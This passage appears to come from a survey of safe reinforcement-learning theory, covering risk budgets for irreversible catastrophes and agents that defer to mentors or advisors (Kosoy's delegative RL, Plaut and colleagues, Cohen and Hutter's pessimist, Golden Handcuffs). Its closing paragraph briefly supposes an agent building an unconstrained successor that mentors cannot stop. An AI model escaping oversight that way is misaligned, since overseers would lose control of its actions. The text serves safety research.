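Kosoy's model for this was the sequence from evolution to humanity to individual people, perhaps followed by artificial general intelligence. She proposed assuming that the world lets agents explore each new "layer of reality" safely once they have studied the earlier ones. Her critic replied that most species have died out, and that nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy answered that, under her assumption, people already know enough from earlier layers to avoid starting a war to test a theory. The critic accepted the idea as a research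 direction but doubted that our world meets the assumption, and so objected to treating algorithms that depend on it as safe.

Kosoy herself saw a risk that the assumption is trivial. Any class of worlds that some algorithm can learn satisfies it if that algorithm counts as the first learner in the chain. To avoid this, the assumption has to restrict the first learner, for instance by limiting its computing power.

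Using the chain as a release procedure also requires someone to establish that the next learner's rate is low before it takes over. To show by trial that the rate is below one in a million, with 95% confidence, the learner must run for about three million steps without falling into a trap. If the rate is exactly one in a million, a trial of that length has a 95% chance of ending in a trap. The evidence about each new learner therefore has to come from what its predecessors learned, or from tests in which the traps aren't real.

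## Protecting every step when one error is irreversible

Suppose an agent's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe at step t, if it has not caused one already, is 1/(t + 1). The chance tends to zero, so the agent becomes safe in the limit. But its probability of getting through the first T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

After a million steps that is about one in a million. Catastrophe is certain in the long run, even though each step is safer than the one before.

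If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the agent survives for ever with probability ½. The difference lies in the sums. The first series of chances adds up to infinity, and the second to about 0.64. If the chances add up to s, then

1 − s ≤ probability of never causing a catastrophe ≤ e⁻ˢ

An agent that should survive forever with 99% probability can therefore take a total risk of about 1% over its whole life, including its first steps. If the risk is 50% at step 1 and halves at every step, it quickly approaches zero, but the agent still has a 71% chance of catastrophe, most of it from the first two steps.

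"No catastrophe ever happens" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a specific step. A cap on the probability of a violation restricts behaviour over every finite beginning, unlike a guarantee about only the limit.

### Can the budget be zero?

Cohen argued in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, an online post, that no agent can be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. He imagines an agent that correctly interprets evidence about what people value. Such an agent can learn almost any set of values, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of writing exactly this sequence. The agent is presumably still safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner can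 allow for.

Cohen was willing to accept this risk and asked what designers could aim for that is stronger than asymptotic safety. Some commenters pointed out that his argument rules out only a probability of exactly 1. If the fatal sequence takes 1,000 particular bit flips, each with an independent chance of one in a million, the probability of all of them is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. One commenter added that the agent would probably need more evidence to change its beliefs as its data accumulated, so the risk could also shrink over time. Another proposed a PAC-type bound, which would guarantee with a stated probability that the agent stays close to optimal from a stated time onwards.

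Another suggestion was faster convergence, which helps only if the early risks are also small, as the halving-risk example shows. Kosoy replied that agents that delegate some of their decisions already have a guarantee that is not merely asymptotic.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor (her term for a mentor) and observe what the advisor does. She proves a regret bound for worlds that may contain traps and never reset the agent. An agent without help can't have such a bound, because of the two worlds with opposite first moves.

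The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above some ε. A sane advisor can still perform poorly. Earlier work required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* removed that requirement.

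The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's behaviour. It plans by Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random for each short episode. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. It updates its beliefs after every observation and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η.

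The advisor avoids traps, so any action it might take is safe. The agent therefore never enters a trap by its own choice as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, but it might if it discards that hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability that it ever discards the true one is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9% with ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

The agent does not have to delegate forever, because it learns by delegating. It delegates a planned action only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η imply that the advisor never takes this action, and others with a combined probability of at least η imply that the advisor takes it with a probability above ε. Watching the advisor therefore helps the agent decide between them. There is only a limited amount to learn about N hypotheses, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). Ignoring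 constants, this bound is about 230,000 for ε = 0.01 and the figures above.

The regret bound is less encouraging because it shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, so halving it requires a horizon 16 times as long. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.01 and recoverable errors that lose about nine steps' worth of reward, the bound falls to 1% only when the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) reaches about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, again ignoring constants. The designer also has to fix γ in advance, since η and the length of the episodes depend on it. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

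In the discussion of cosmic rays, Cohen asked whether the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the advisor take it there. Kosoy answered that the agent generalises, so it can take an action in a new state if its remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor might take it there. The bound depends on the number of hypotheses instead of the number of states. She has also extended the theory to advisors with a small chance of error. She hoped to go beyond finite processes by assuming that a baseline policy always stays within reach of the best course. One reader objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

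### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to maximise its probability of surviving all T rounds. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability it maximises. Its regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own. The agent never observes payoffs, since people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

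The agent needs some way to generalise to inputs it has not asked the mentor about. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar input is nearly as safe as asking again. Under this assumption, if two inputs are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other adds at most Lr to the risk, where L is a constant.

Being able to ask a mentor for help is not enough by itself. If an agent's queries to the mentor become an ever smaller share of its rounds, its worst-case regret provably tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, although the mentor would be certain to.

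For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The interval is divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section a coin toss decides which of two actions has no risk. The other action has a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, an average of 1 in 40,000. An agent with a million rounds and 1,000 queries can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The risks it takes add up to about 11, so its probability of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

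This example needs far more sections than queries, and far more rounds than sections. Each round carries little risk. With a million sections, a wrong action would carry an average risk of 1 in 4 million, and even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if errors were harmless. It is sufficient for the class to have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated on particular values.

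The algorithm limits the number of errors by keeping a weight for each candidate policy and lowering the weights of those that disagree with the mentor at randomly timed queries. It limits the risk of each error by asking for help before it takes an action, unless the mentor chose the same action for an earlier input that is close enough to the present one. Any wrong action it takes is therefore close to a case where the mentor chose that action.

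When a single number describes each input, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the results are as follows.

| Planned rounds | Errors | Added risk per error | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

The longer run has a lower total risk, even though risk can only accumulate as a run goes on, because the two rows describe different agents. A designer who plans for a billion rounds sets a stricter limit on how far an input may be from a familiar one, so the agent is more careful from its first round. The bound shrinks as the planned horizon grows, and for any particular plan it covers every round up to T.

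A guarantee for a fixed horizon T doesn't cover what happens after T. The standard remedy is to start a new run with twice the horizon whenever one ends. If the first run lasts a million rounds, the added risks of all the runs in this example total about 5%, however long the agent continues. If the first run lasts one round, the early runs alone can exhaust the risk budget.

All these risks add to the mentor's own risk. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

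### When actions change the world

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore consider Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, in which some actions are irreversible and the agent also has to earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with the total the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting state. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, every later step counts towards the agent's regret.

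The proof needs no new algorithm. The bounds on added risk hold simultaneously for every payoff function that allows the agent to generalise between similar states, so the proof can use payoffs that measure how likely the agent is to end up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If the total added risk over T steps is at most R, the agent's expected loss of reward is at most (T + 1)R. Since R shrinks as the horizon grows, the average loss per step tends to zero, and so does the share of steps with a query.

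The horizon needed to reach a given average loss rises steeply with the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average loss of 1% takes 100 million steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ steps in ten. This is because the agent needs more queries to cover a space with more dimensions. To address this, the authors suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples.

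The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually indicate similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to recognise that the two cases were not alike. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. Kosoy's agent needs no measure of similarity, and it can approach the best possible reward even if its advisor is mediocre. This agent is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance, but unlike Kosoy's, it doesn't need a finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth.

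### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first posted October 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that input.

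If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. If every input is at a distance equal to the number of rounds T, no agent can guarantee an average regret that vanishes. In that case, a single trial might lose about as much as the agent could gain over the whole run, and always abstaining might forgo all of that gain.

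Their algorithm abstains whenever the input is farther away than ln T. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. For random inputs from any fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero as the planned T grows.

With L = 1, this limits the loss in any round to about 14 in a run of a million rounds, ignoring noise in the rewards. The agent can still begin badly, because it learns which cells are harmful by committing in them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run could make up for any loss. A longer run could not make up for falling into a trap, and here the agent has nobody to ask about traps.

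### A pessimist that respects precedent

The agents described so far need a finite list of hypotheses, a measure of similarity or a safe way to do nothing. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead start with a very large class of possible worlds, where states need not recur and errors need not be reversible. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

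An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates the reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. One possible model of the world matches the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model predicts as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, it remains among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks an action with a positive worst-case value, or defers to the mentor if there is none.

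Let w be the prior probability of the true world, and let the copy's prior probability be c times as large. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

This holds for the agent's whole lifetime because the true world's probability seldom falls far below its starting value, w. For example, the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of w is at most 1%. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, but some program must be able to recognise E within the time and memory limits on the agent's world-models.

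The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and c is 2⁻⁵⁰, an agent with a 99% guarantee can ignore only about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the true world. If this raises w to ½, the agent can ignore about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The agent's usefulness is guaranteed only in the limit. Its value eventually nearly matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring tends to zero, but neither result includes a rate, so the agent may achieve very little for an arbitrarily long but finite time. This is much less serious than what BoMAI's theorem permits, because there safety itself is guaranteed only eventually.

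The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But in an online post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and would almost certainly be less likely to do better than a human. He did not know how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism that safety requires.

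### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an ordinary Bayesian agent by widening the range of rewards it believes possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

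Whenever the highest value that the agent expects to achieve is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. If the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L for ever, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1)q

This is −1 when q = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a suspicion of 0.2% is therefore enough to trigger a hand-over.

The agent has such suspicions about new events because its prior includes every world that a program can simulate, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any event that a short program can recognise, the prior includes worlds that match all experience so far but give a reward of −L for ever once the event has happened. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar hell, which the agent can never test, to lock an agent into an arbitrary policy, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen use theirs to keep the agent close to what its mentors have done.

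The main safety result, Corollary 6, concerns the optimiser, meaning the part of the agent that pursues reward. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide whether an event has occurred. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ

the optimiser never triggers the event before a mentor has done so. The corollary covers every step from the first, and holds with certainty instead of high probability.

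One or two accidental precedents don't remove the protection. If L is 1,000 times the required size, a mentor must also be responsible for the next 35 occurrences. "The agent has taken an action" is itself a very simple event, so the agent avoids a bad beginning by leaving its first actions to mentors. If L is a billion times the size that this event requires, mentors have to take at least the first two million actions.

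Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a period of mentor control starts with probability t^(−1/3), and its length grows slowly. With γ = 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

With this schedule, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Ebtekar and Cohen give an explicit bound on the total squared shortfall. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total over T steps cannot exceed T, and the bound is informative only once it is below T. If L = 999, γ = 0.99, there is one mentor and the true world has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this takes about 2 × 10²⁵ steps.

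Hand-overs for safety, unlike those for exploration, have a limit that doesn't depend on time. Over an infinite run, their expected number is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is again the prior probability of the true world. With the same figures, this is about 6.9 million. Each of these hand-overs requires the agent to expect negative rewards with some probability. The rewards never come, so the models that predicted them lose credibility. Like the cap on "I don't know" answers for learners that announce their ignorance, the bound doesn't determine when the hand-overs happen.

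The table compares this agent with the earlier pessimist.

| | Cohen and Hutter's pessimist | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case among the most probable models | A very low reward that the prior allows |
| A mentor is first to cause a covered event | With high probability | Always |
| Safety depends on the prior probability of the true world | Yes | No |
| Performance | Eventually at least close to that of one mentor, with no rate | Close to that of the best of several mentors or better, with a rate |

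A wider margin of safety makes the agent slower to become useful. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the required L, which doubles the cap on safety hand-overs. In the example above, each extra bit also multiplies the time until the performance bound becomes informative by about 64.

### What protection at every step costs

Golden Handcuffs is uncomputable because its prior covers all programs. Cohen and Hutter's version can be restricted to events and worlds that a computer can handle in limited time, but it is practical only for very simple classes of models. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, can approximate the method.

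An approximation would still need a value for L. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the constant C exists but don't calculate it, and nobody can be sure how many bits it takes to describe an unforeseen catastrophe. If the designer underestimates K + C by ten bits, L is about a thousand times too small, and Corollary 6 then gives no guarantee about the first occurrence. Cohen and Hutter's β has the same problem, because it depends on c and w. With the right values, these theorems rule out a catastrophe at step 1, but a designer can't tell whether a particular agent has those values.

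All the designs with a mentor also depend on the mentor's judgement. The mentor only has to know a safe action when the agent asks, whereas a supervisor who vetoes actions would have to recognise every dangerous plan. But the mentor takes over in situations that the agent has helped to create, and often does so because they are unfamiliar. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study whether a mentor can avoid catastrophe in these conditions.

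An agent that avoids unprecedented events avoids all of them, including good ones. If no mentor can cure a certain disease, and a short program can recognise the cure, the Golden Handcuffs agent will not cure the disease either. More capable or more adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs. If a short program can recognise the building of such a successor and no mentor has ever done it, Corollary 6 covers it like any other event. Otherwise, a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.
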